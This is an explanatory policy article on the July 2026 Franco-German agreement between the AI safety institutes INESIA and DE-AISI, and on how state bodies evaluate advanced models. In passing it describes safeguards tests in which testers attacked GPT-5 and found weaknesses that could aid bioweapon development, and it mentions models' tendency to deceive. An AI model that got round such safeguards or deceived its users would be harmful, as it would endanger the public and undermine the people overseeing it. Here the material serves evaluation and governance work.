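# The Franco-German agreement of July 2026 on evaluating advanced AI models

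## What state evaluators of AI do, and how France and Germany decide together

On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on the safety and security of advanced AI. An AI safety institute is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time (often called frontier models). Most of these institutes have no regulatory power. France's is INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence. Germany had only just decided to create its own, the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). The agreement came out of that day's Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular joint meeting of the two governments. How much it can achieve depends partly on what a state can learn by testing AI models and partly on how binding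 a text from that Council is.

### What an evaluation is

Advanced AI models develop their abilities during training on very large amounts of data. Because developers do not program these abilities one by one, even they have to try a new model to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

A capability test measures how well a model performs set tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute ran such tests to compare the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, once a dangerous cyber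 skill appears in a closed model, governments will have about half a year to prepare before it appears in an open model that no company can withdraw.

Tests of behaviour look at what a model does when it could do otherwise. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The researchers built it from the ways real users ask that question, in five languages and in both text and speech. Disclosure takes hardly any skill, since a current model can easily produce the sentence "I am an AI".

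Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them. In a safeguards test, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get past these protections. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

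The result of any of these tests depends on how much effort the tester makes. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model with a larger computing budget can work longer on a problem and try more approaches. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the ability being tested, whereas success proves that it does. This is a problem for a small institute, because its reassuring results are its least trustworthy.

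### What a state can test that a company may not

Developers run all these kinds of tests themselves and know their own models better than any outsider, but they don't know what governments keep secret. If a model gives a user instructions for a weapon, the tester has to know how such a weapon is made to judge whether the instructions would work. States classify much of that knowledge, and most of a company's staff could not lawfully see it. Similarly, a realistic test of how useful a model would be in an attack on a power grid or a military network would draw on the target's actual weak points and on what hostile states already know how to do.

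The British institute is set up for this kind of work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), based on a reporter's visit, says that its staff include people from the intelligence agencies, academics and former employees of technology companies, and that it works with Britain's national security agencies. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told Parliament that it works with "the national security community and government experts", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot check such work, because a government can publish the fact that a model failed a classified test but can hardly publish the questions.

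A state tester also sees competing companies' models side by side, which no developer does before release. The Star reported that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One company's report on its own model could not have shown that the problem was industry-wide.

### How AI safety institutes arose

Britain set up the first government-backed AI safety body in the world, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies. The body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. When one of the institute's founders arrived in Whitehall that June, the responsible department employed only one AI researcher. In November 2023 the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders concluded that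 powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, the institute's then director and its chief technology officer. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that month, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Britain's AI Security Institute is now large by the standards of such bodies. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had signed access agreements with the major developers, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the finance ministry added £120 million for testing new systems and developing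 technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute developed within DSIT, which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026).

The institute still mainly gives advice and cannot itself require anything of developers, but its advice can reach the head of government. In late November 2026, its two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs the next day. In the same session, which an MP on the committee transcribed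 (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he set out four principles for AI, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks.

Within about six months of Bletchley, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed with their own institutes, and the European Union had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which covers how such bodies should cooperate. France and Germany both signed, along with Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

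The Statement of Intent uses noncommittal language. The signatories "commend" the work of creating AI safety institutes and express a "shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models, exchanging evaluations or writing them jointly, and monitoring incidents. The signatories also declare an ambition to build an international network of institutes, which has since run joint tests. The Statement is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, in which the participating countries "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In these passages, no country promises to found an institute by a given date.

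Germany's National Security Council decided on DE-AISI on 8 June 2026, a little over two years after Seoul. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, by five legal scholars (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), describes the decision as implementing the country's Seoul commitment, with the British institute as an inspiration. "Commitment" somewhat overstates what Germany signed. Still, the case suggests that such a text can have an effect, because it gave supporters of a German institute something to point to until the government acted.

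### An institute is not a regulator

A regulator can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the country's online safety law and can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, according to DSIT. The AI Security Institute has no such powers. OpenAI voluntarily fixed the weaknesses the institute found in GPT-5. If the company had refused, the institute could have warned ministers, but they had no legal power specifically for holding back such a model.

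British MPs have started to treat this as a fault. The institute, known as AISI, "is not a regulator", the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee argued that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor the disclosure of incidents, and leaves open what happens when the state and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. It counted ten gaps in the British framework and recommended that the government close them. These include the lack of a statutory right to examine models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment.

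There is a serious argument for giving the tester little power. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups in the German debate want DE-AISI kept clearly separate from the regulators so that developers will trust it and cooperate. A company takes a smaller risk in showing an unfinished model to outsiders if they cannot fine it for what they find, and it may also talk more freely about methods and near misses. This works only as long as the company wants the test, and the MPs' complaint is about cases where it does not.

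One way to have both is to give the powers to someone other than the testers. The EU's AI Act partly does this. The European Commission supervises the companies that provide the most advanced models, while bodies such as INESIA and DE-AISI have no such authority over them. Whether the testers' findings reach the Commission then depends on how the work is organised and, in this case, on cooperation across borders.

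### The Franco-German Council of Ministers

France and Germany have unusually extensive routines for that kind of cooperation. These go back to the Élysée Treaty, which President Charles de Gaulle and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed on 22 January 1963 and which led to regular working relations between the two countries' ministries. On the treaty's fortieth anniversary, in 2003, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder turned the existing government consultations into a joint Council of Ministers, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Franco-German Councils of Ministers* (2025). In 2019, Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron signed a second treaty, the Treaty of Aachen, which updates the Élysée Treaty without replacing it. Its Article 21 covers closer cooperation on digital change, according to the German Federal Ministry of Transport's *Franco-German cooperation*. The two states had therefore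 already agreed by treaty to cooperate in a field that includes AI.

The Council brings together the French president, the German chancellor and all or some of their ministers, alternately in France and in Germany. Officially it meets once or twice a year, but lately it has met less often. The 22nd meeting, which DW reported as Merkel's last, was in 2021, and the 26th was in July 2026, which makes four in about five years. According to the French Foreign Ministry, each country has a Commissioner for Franco-German cooperation who prepares the meetings and follows up on the decisions.

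The documents the ministers sign are mostly political. On 17 July 2026 the research ministers signed a joint action plan on research, a declaration of intent on fusion energy and a position paper on a planned EU law on quantum technologies. The German research minister and the French economy minister also signed a roadmap on breakthrough innovations, according to a German ministry release republished as Silicon Saxony's *BMFTR* (2026), which lists all four documents. Such documents state what the two governments intend to do. They generally create no duty that a court could enforce, and a later government can let them lapse without breaking any law.

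Some of them still produce results. The roadmap on breakthrough innovations came from a task force that the previous Council set up in Toulon in August 2025. The task force reported in June 2026, and the ministers signed the roadmap a month later. In Toulon, the Franco-German Council of Ministers (2025) also took up a list of concrete border projects, from health care to geothermal energy, and included monitoring. Older results include the link between the French and German high-speed rail systems, the tram line from Strasbourg to Kehl and a common history textbook for schools. Public authorities largely run or pay for these things themselves.

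The 26th Council, held at Augustusburg Palace in Brühl near Cologne, also had to deal with the collapse of the joint combat aircraft FCAS, one of the largest projects the two countries had undertaken. Both governments had backed the project, but it also needed the companies' agreement, and it failed on the industrial side. Chancellor Friedrich Merz spoke of a "sobering reality", as quoted in the German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026). The government's short summary of the day mentions AI once, beside microelectronics and fusion, as a technology to support, and omits the cooperation on AI safety. That cooperation will also depend on companies. Most of the firms that develop the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and none of these firms took part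 in the Council.

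## What the two governments agreed on 17 July 2026

No AI company took part, so the two governments could promise only what their own ministries and institutes would do. They did so in two texts. One is a three-sentence paragraph headed "AI Safety" in the conclusions that the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026), also called the Council of Ministers, adopted at its meeting. The other is a joint statement on AI safety and security, which the governments published the same day.

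The ministers met in Brühl, a smaller town near Bonn, though some accounts place the agreement in Bonn itself. The conclusions are datelined Augustusburg, the palace in Brühl, and the dpa report *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026) also places the agreement there. The confusion may have arisen because the leaders moved around the region a good deal. Photographs from the Bulgarian news agency BTA (2026) show Merz and Macron outside a hotel in Bergisch Gladbach on the eve of the Council. On 17 July the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) met at Nörvenich, an air base west of Brühl, and adopted its own conclusions. The AI safety paragraph is in the general document from Brühl, among the civilian subjects.

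### The AI safety paragraph, commitment by commitment

The two governments "have agreed to step up their cooperation on AI safety and security" through "future collaboration" between their institutes. They name INESIA but refer to DE-AISI only as its "German counterpart", because Germany had decided to create DE-AISI less than six weeks earlier and did not formally announce it until 31 August. The word "future" was accurate, since DE-AISI was hardly able to collaborate with anyone in July.

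The institutes will also "share best practices". That could mean how much computing power to give a model in a test, how to write tasks that cannot have been in its training data, or how to score an answer that is half right. This is the easiest kind of cooperation, since an institute can describe a method without revealing which model failed or what secret knowledge the test drew on. The promise does not cover results, so INESIA could keep it without ever telling its German counterpart what it had found in a particular model.

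The governments also agreed to build capability "through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". Much of what an experienced tester knows is hard to write down, so the obvious way to share it is to lend staff. For example, a German engineer could spend some months in Paris, or a French one could help set up the first tests in Germany. The governments do not mention such postings. At first, knowledge would flow mostly from France to Germany, because only France had a working institute.

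In the last sentence, the two countries themselves, rather than their institutes, promise closer ties between their institutions and a contribution to "European efforts in this field". They don't name these efforts, but the AI Act is an obvious candidate. Another is the action plan on cybersecurity and AI that the Commission had presented ten days earlier, on 7 July (European Commission, *Kommission legt EU-Aktionsplan für Cybersicherheit und künstliche Intelligenz vor*, 2026). The plan is meant to counter the misuse of advanced models to find software weaknesses and automate attacks, and to use such models for defence. Institutes that measure a model's cyber capabilities could contribute to either the AI Act or the plan.

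Very little of this was new. France and Germany had already signed a list of possible steps in Seoul in 2024. In Brühl they replaced "may" with "will" but dropped the more demanding steps, such as writing evaluations jointly and monitoring incidents.

### Safety in one chapter, industry in another

The paragraph is in the third chapter of the conclusions, on strengthening society and bringing people closer together, just before a passage on protecting minors online. The first chapter, on competitiveness, covers AI at much greater length under the heading "Digital Sovereignty, AI and Datacentres". There the governments commit to streamlined, innovation-friendly rules and faster adoption of AI in industry. They also promote a European Frontier AI initiative, which is meant to strengthen Europe's own work on advanced AI with computing power, talent, research and investment. The next step was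 to set up, "in the very short term", the entities that would run the initiative, and the governments expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer.

Neither passage refers to the other. This may only reflect how the document is organised, but it leaves a practical problem unresolved. France and Germany want to help produce advanced European models and also to run the institutes that test them for faults. A government that has put money and prestige into a model has a reason to hope for a good result. Covering testing in a separate chapter, and preferably assigning it to different officials, offers some protection against this conflict of interest. The protection would be stronger if the governments had also agreed that INESIA and DE-AISI would test models from the initiative as strictly as American or Chinese ones.

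### What the joint statement adds

The joint statement uses the German institute's name, DE-AISI. According to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*, INESIA and DE-AISI will cooperate with the two countries' ministries, including the German Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation. The conclusions mention only cooperation between the two institutes. Involving the ministries could help, because they can approve budgets and postings that an institute's staff cannot. It also brings the testers closer to officials who have other aims for AI, such as the industrial aims described in the first chapter.

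The statement seems to include those aims too. According to MLex's summary that afternoon, *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), the two countries will strengthen their cooperation on AI safety and AI development. Some projects were already under way to advance "a shared voice in the global AI market". That economic and diplomatic purpose is odd for a safety institute, because its findings may well hurt sales. The governments also intend the partnership to complement and deepen existing frameworks of the EU, the UN and others.

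### No stated link to enforcement of the AI Act

The AI safety paragraph does not mention the AI Act, the EU's AI law, and MLex reports only the general reference to EU frameworks, with no role for the institutes in enforcement. The phrase "European efforts" could be read to include such a role, and some of the officials may have intended that. But the governments did not promise in the conclusions that their institutes would pass findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, or test anything at its request.

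The two governments were much more explicit about EU law in the passage on minors. They declared themselves strongly committed to fully enforcing EU law protecting minors, named the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and set up a regular high-level exchange between the German agency for the protection of minors in the media (BzKJ) and the French media regulator ARCOM. The form of the document therefore allowed them to tie a bilateral exchange to the enforcement of a particular EU law. The two passages differ partly because ARCOM is a regulator, while INESIA and DE-AISI have no comparable powers over the companies they would be testing.

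### The similar text with Britain

Germany made a very similar agreement with the United Kingdom in the summer of 2026, set out in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Both this statement and the Franco-German conclusions contain the phrase "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise", and in both the governments promise to share best practice and deepen institutional cooperation. Germany is the only country in both agreements, so its officials probably reused the wording from one agreement in the other. This makes it risky to read much into the exact wording agreed in Brühl.

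The British-German text is the more specific of the two. The governments are to share practice "on AI evaluation", including what advanced AI means for cybersecurity. They name the bodies involved: the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute on the British side, and the digital ministry, the interior ministry and DE-AISI on the German side. They also undertake to "align research priorities", which the AI safety paragraph from Brühl does not mention. This may be the most useful commitment for small institutes, because one could concentrate on cyber skills and the other on biological weapons, rather than both spending money on the same test.

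Germany's agreement with Britain, which is outside the EU, was thus more detailed than its conclusions with France, its closest partner in the EU. The comparison is slightly unfair, since ministers had to fit dozens of subjects into the conclusions, and the joint statement with France also involves the ministries. Still, Britain had more to offer in the short run because its institute was already large and experienced.

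Another difference is a reservation about the EU AI Office. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, is quoted beside the British-German text as saying that the cooperation reflects Germany's membership of the EU and "the competences attributed to the EU AI Office by the EU AI regulation". In other words, Germany cannot promise Britain anything that the AI Act has given to the Commission. Wildberger added that the cooperation leaves each country free to work with other partners. The AI safety paragraph agreed in Brühl has no such reservation. France and Germany did not need one, because the AI Act binds them both, so its absence does not mean that they claim a larger role for themselves.

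### How binding the agreement is

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, because the ministers had set down commitments in them. In principle, the conclusions of a Council of Ministers could bind France and Germany in the same way.

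Several things suggest that this paragraph is not legally binding. Treaty drafters usually write "shall" for a duty and "will" for an intention, and this paragraph uses only "will". It has no clause on when it takes effect, how a party can leave or who settles a dispute. The German version of the conclusions, *Schlussfolgerungen des 26. Deutsch-Französischen Ministerrats* (Franco-German Ministerial Council, 2026), is labelled a "courtesy translation", whereas the German and French versions of treaties between the two countries are normally equally authentic. When the governments want a binding text, they negotiate one. Elsewhere in the conclusions, for example, they aim to finish a new intergovernmental agreement on police and customs as soon as possible.

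The two governments' *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), issued a month before the Council, states in a note on its first page that it is "of a political nature" and should guide discussions and legislation at EU level. The AI safety paragraph has no such note, but it is also a political promise. If Germany never sent an expert to Paris, France could complain at the next Council but could not take the matter to court.

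A political text can still set deadlines, commit money or require reports, and several other passages of the conclusions include a date or a fixed routine. The table compares some of these passages with the AI safety paragraph.

| Subject in the conclusions | Who does the work | Date or fixed routine |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | INESIA and its German counterpart | None |
| Protection of minors online | BzKJ and ARCOM | Regular high-level exchange of experts |
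| Digital finance | A joint task force | Final report by the end of 2026 |
| Car industry | The two governments | Joint approach by the end of the summer |
| Future of work, including AI at the workplace | A joint expert group | Quarterly meetings |

The AI safety paragraph also gives no budget or staff numbers and mentions no joint test, and neither does MLex's summary of the joint statement. The two governments were more specific in 2025 about another partnership that did not yet exist. *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), which the German digital ministry (BMDS) issued jointly with France, named the companies and four areas of work, starting with administrative software that has AI built in.

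### Whether so light a text was sensible

The best reason for an agreement with few specific commitments was that the German institute was still being set up. Pralle and colleagues describe its "virtual beginnings" and say its scope was still unsettled in August. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, found in early September that the government had yet to decide on the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what should happen when its researchers discover a serious risk. If Germany had promised in July to run two joint tests a year with a fixed number of staff, it might well have had to break that promise, because it had not yet hired the staff or authorised the work.

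A loose agreement is also quicker to reach and easier to change than a treaty. A treaty can need the approval of both parliaments, which takes months or years, while new models appear every few weeks and tests that are hard for them one year are easy the next. A list of joint tests fixed in July 2026 might have been out of date before the institutes ran the first one. The governments also could not guarantee access to models that belong to companies, or divide up tasks that the AI Act gives to the Commission. A loose agreement can also lead to something more formal, as when the Toulon task force on breakthrough innovation led to a signed roadmap.

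The task force had a specific job and a report to deliver, but for AI safety nobody can say what would count as failure. A single video call between Paris and Berlin would count as exchanging knowledge, and a shared slide deck would count as sharing best practice. An understaffed institute puts off work that nobody is waiting for, and good evaluations take enough work to occupy all its staff. With so little to measure, the two Commissioners for Franco-German cooperation can hardly do more than ask whether the two sides are in touch.

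The more serious gap is that the AI safety paragraph does not require INESIA to warn its German counterpart if it finds, for example, that a widely used model gives real help with an attack on hospitals. The paragraph also has no rules on whether INESIA may share such a finding when the developer has granted access in confidence or the test relies on classified knowledge. In the paper on digital sovereignty, the two governments had stressed that national security remains each state's sole responsibility. Both would probably share such a warning anyway, through their intelligence services if necessary. It would be better to settle the rules before such a case arises, because companies will also want to know who can see reports on their models.

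The lack of joint tests and staff numbers in July is excusable because DE-AISI was still unsettled, but the lack of any reporting requirement is not. The ministers could have asked the two institutes to present a work plan at the next Council, which would have required no funding and no final decision on the German institute's legal form or location. They were willing to set up a routine of this kind between BzKJ and ARCOM on the same day.

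### Reception and follow-up

The agreement attracted little attention. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *France, Germany expand defence partnership as Europe seeks more military autonomy* (2026), opened with defence and economic competition from China. The dpa report listed AI with space, fusion and quantum technology as a field in which Europe should become more independent. Coverage of the cooperation on safety came mainly from the specialist press.

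Germany's formal announcement of DE-AISI on 31 August removed the most obvious obstacle to cooperation, since INESIA now had a publicly announced counterpart. By early December 2026, no joint test, work plan or staff exchange under the July agreement had become public. This is little evidence of whether cooperation had begun, because five months is a short time for a new institute and early contacts between testers would not normally make the news.

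A larger diplomatic step, involving more countries, followed on 9 November 2026, when the French presidency published a declaration on its website, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government released the same text the next day as a diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its supporters declare a shared interest in advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available, and state that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The declaration extends the general reasoning behind the July agreement to a wider group, but does not further define the work between INESIA and DE-AISI.

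The next Council of Ministers should be in France, since the two countries usually take turns hosting, and it is the first obvious occasion for the governments to report on their institutes' joint work. Macron may no longer be president by then, because France elects his successor in spring 2027, and a new president may have other priorities.

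## INESIA, the French evaluation institute

The July agreement commits the two institutes to very little, so its effect depends on what they can do, and INESIA was the only one already at work. Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI and the digital economy, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, less than a week before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Four existing public bodies work under the INESIA name to a common plan, and two government departments steer them.

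In the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the French government presented INESIA as a way to create trust in AI and as a first in Europe. Britain's institute is older, so INESIA was at most a first in the EU.

### Who steers it

The original plan was more academic. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, an online guide from before the summit, describes a decision to create a National Center for AI Evaluation jointly under Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and a standards body, presumably the national testing laboratory LNE. By January 2025 the government had added ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a centre of expertise that helps regulators analyse digital services. It had also put the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) in the lead, alongside the Directorate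 General for Enterprise (DGE), according to an InDiplomacy report based on a French Foreign Ministry announcement.

The SGDSN, now headed by Nicolas Roche, works for the prime minister. It coordinates the ministries on defence and security, oversees the protection of state secrets, and includes ANSSI. It can therefore bring together people cleared to see classified material and decide what they may share, which makes it well suited to host the tests that only a state can run. This would have been much harder for a centre under Inria and a laboratory.

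The DGE, one of INESIA's two steering bodies, is part of the economy ministry, and its main job is to help French companies grow. Its officials know the industry, but they also want French AI companies to succeed. If INESIA found a serious fault in a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, the DGE would have a reason to avoid publicity. INESIA therefore already has a conflict between promoting European models and testing them.

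In June 2026 the economy ministry gained a Directorate for AI and Digital Affairs (DIAN) to steer AI strategy. Delpech (2026), in *Création de la « Direction de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique »*, mocked the change as typical of a ministry that never really abolishes a structure but enlarges it or adds another. If the DGE's role in INESIA passes to the new directorate, the conflict will worsen, because the officials in charge of AI strategy will also steer the testers.

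### What the four members contribute

ANSSI brings experience of real attacks. It defines the cybersecurity of an AI system much like that of any other computer system, as the study of the system's weaknesses and ways to fix them, so that an attacker cannot read its secrets, tamper with it or disable it. The weaknesses may be in a single component, the overall design or the way an organisation has connected the system to the rest of its network. The definition excludes wrong answers and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

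LNE, the national laboratory for metrology (the science of measurement), covers much of what ANSSI leaves out. LNE (2025) reports that it has worked on AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots. Its staff know how to build a test that gives the same result when someone else repeats it, which is hard when a system may answer the same question differently each time.

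Inria contributes research, and PEReN contributes experience of working for regulators. The two already cooperate on RegalIA, a project that Inria launched in 2020 to find out how the algorithms of platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. This is useful preparation for testing closed AI models, because in both cases researchers usually have to infer how a system works from its behaviour. Public authorities, including the national Court of Auditors, have asked for the project's expertise.

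None of the four members specialises in biology or chemistry, so none could easily judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. The SGDSN could bring in such specialists, because it also coordinates the state's planning for biological and chemical attacks. ANSSI's definition also leaves a gap. It covers protecting an AI system from attackers, but governments also want to know how well an advanced model can attack other systems. ANSSI's experts are well placed to test this, although the definition does not include it.

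### No legal personality

INESIA "does not have legal personality (no new entity is created)", Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, said in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). One of its members or the state therefore has to hire staff, buy computing time and sign confidentiality agreements with developers, because INESIA cannot do so in its own name. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) likewise describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the main existing national specialists.

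The arrangement saved time. By the launch, Inria had worked on evaluation with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for over a year and had held agreements with each for several years. A new public body would have needed a statute, a director and premises before it could start testing.

INESIA was set up without a large team of its own, which matters more than its lack of legal personality. The British institute, which grew up inside a ministry, is not a separate legal entity either, but it has a large staff and budget of its own. Inria's account of the launch gives neither a headcount nor a budget for INESIA. INESIA's members employ the people who do the work and decide how much time these people can spare.

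It is also hard to tell how much the French state will spend on testing. *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that the draft budget for 2027 has no article on AI, and that the €655 million the prime minister promised for AI in June 2026 do not clearly appear in it. The money may still be included, but the promise is difficult to check because a French budget bill grants most funds through broad spending programmes, and money for AI can be spread over several of them.

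The Cour des comptes (2025), France's Court of Auditors, examined the second phase of the national AI strategy, in which the state invested €1.1 billion from 2023 to 2025. The government had launched this phase without a prior evaluation. Its priorities, budget and timetable then shifted considerably, partly because public finances were tight and partly because the government moved money to generative AI. INESIA is exposed to similar changes because it depends on the budgets of four bodies, each of which has other work to pay for.

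### A programme wider than advanced models

At the launch, Le Voyer described three main tasks for INESIA. It was to consolidate a research programme led by Inria, support the regulator in applying the AI Act, and evaluate and compare the performance and reliability of AI systems. The last task includes creating benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) where none exist, for example in French.

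Le Voyer saw "a major difference" between INESIA and other AI safety institutes. INESIA works within a legal framework, the AI Act, and is not limited to security or to generative and advanced systems. It is meant to supply measures, methods and test protocols for the obligations in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act.

Those articles apply to what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They require, among other things, good training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and protection against cyberattacks. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, which is the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. The European Commission supervises these models. So the support for regulators that Le Voyer described would mainly help national authorities check products on the French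 market. It would help the Commission only where the same methods also work on advanced models.

Some evaluation methods work for different kinds of AI systems. Measuring whether a system gives stable answers when a user rephrases a question is useful for both a loan-scoring tool and a chatbot. But a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a long cyberattack is of little use for a loan-scoring tool, so a team that has spent its time on such tools will not have one ready.

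There is still a good case for this breadth. Far more people in France will be turned down by a hiring system than will ever be harmed by an AI-assisted weapon, and INESIA can test the hiring system without asking an American company for early access. But this breadth leaves the institute less time for advanced models, the subject of the agreement with Germany.

### Inria's research programme

In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation. The programme is meant to assess the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from LaLIST, a French research information service. The money comes from France 2030, the state's investment plan. Inria runs the programme as the national "programme agency" for digital research, a role in which it organises work across universities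 and institutes as well as in its own laboratories.

This is very probably the research programme that Le Voyer named among INESIA's tasks in early 2025, because Le Voyer also mentioned a programme led by Inria through the programme agency. If so, it is INESIA's scientific arm, although Inria controls it. It started almost 20 months after the institute's launch.

Even if Inria spent the whole sum in a single year, it would be roughly a fifth of what the British institute receives annually. This comparison somewhat understates French spending, because the French figure leaves out the salaries that ANSSI, LNE and PEReN already pay. The two sums also pay for different things. Research programmes of this type usually fund doctoral students and young researchers, who need years to produce results. They may well find better ways to test models, which evaluation badly needs because testers still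 disagree about how to measure, for example, a model's tendency to deceive. But they will not be available at short notice when a developer offers a week's access to a new model.

### What INESIA has produced

The first work connected with INESIA was ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of cyber risks. ANSSI led the work, and INESIA's three other members contributed, as did the French data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. They presented it on 7 February 2025, one week after the institute's launch, so they must have done most of the work beforehand. The analysis describes how attackers can exploit AI systems and recommends safer ways to build and connect them. ANSSI based it on consultations with public and private organisations experienced in AI. It is advice for people who use AI and does not assess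 how dangerous any particular advanced model is.

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, co-signed the English version. French and German state experts had therefore agreed on an account of AI's cyber risks more than a year before their governments promised in Brühl to cooperate.

For the same summit, Inria and LNE worked with the government's AI coordination team, the national supercomputing agency GENCI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to prepare a public ranking of language models by their performance in French. Part of the ranking uses questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. Developers test their models mostly in English, so the ranking can help a French company or ministry choose a model. But old exam questions circulate widely online, and a model may have been trained on them, in which case a high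 score partly measures memorization. The ranking also has little to do with safety, because a model that does well in philosophy and mathematics may be harmless or dangerous.

INESIA has also taken part in tests with institutes from other countries, to which France contributed data sets on cybersecurity.

On 7 December 2026 the institute published its first results. *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Boursorama, presents their publication as part of a national effort. France is far behind the United States and China in building AI models and is trying to gain influence through its expertise in making them safe. The report calls INESIA a "surveillance" institute, which suggests more authority than it has.

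When France and Germany made their agreement in July 2026, INESIA had not yet published any results. It first did so a little over 22 months after its launch. Germany was relying on the reputation of the member bodies and on whatever INESIA's staff had shown it in private. Some delay is normal for a body that works with security services, and INESIA may have given ministers findings it never published. But outside researchers can only criticise and improve methods they can read, and for almost two years INESIA gave them little to work with.

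### Whether a coordinating body can keep up

An obvious objection to INESIA is that a body without a large team of its own cannot keep pace with the leading AI companies. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, said in early 2025 that "new models come out every month". Tests also become too easy. On 2 December 2026, Euronews' *Deux modèles d’OpenAI réussissent en 5 h le test de piratage* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had passed Britain's hardest hacking test in five hours. Once models pass a test, it can no longer show which of them is the more capable attacker, so someone has to build a harder one, and the British institute has staff whose main job is to do so.

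INESIA's members have other obligations. If hackers shut down a group of hospitals, ANSSI will need its best people there. LNE sells tests and certificates to companies, PEReN answers to the regulators it serves, and Inria's researchers advance their careers by publishing. An evaluation that needs all four can move only as fast as the busiest one allows, and a small computing budget would slow it further.

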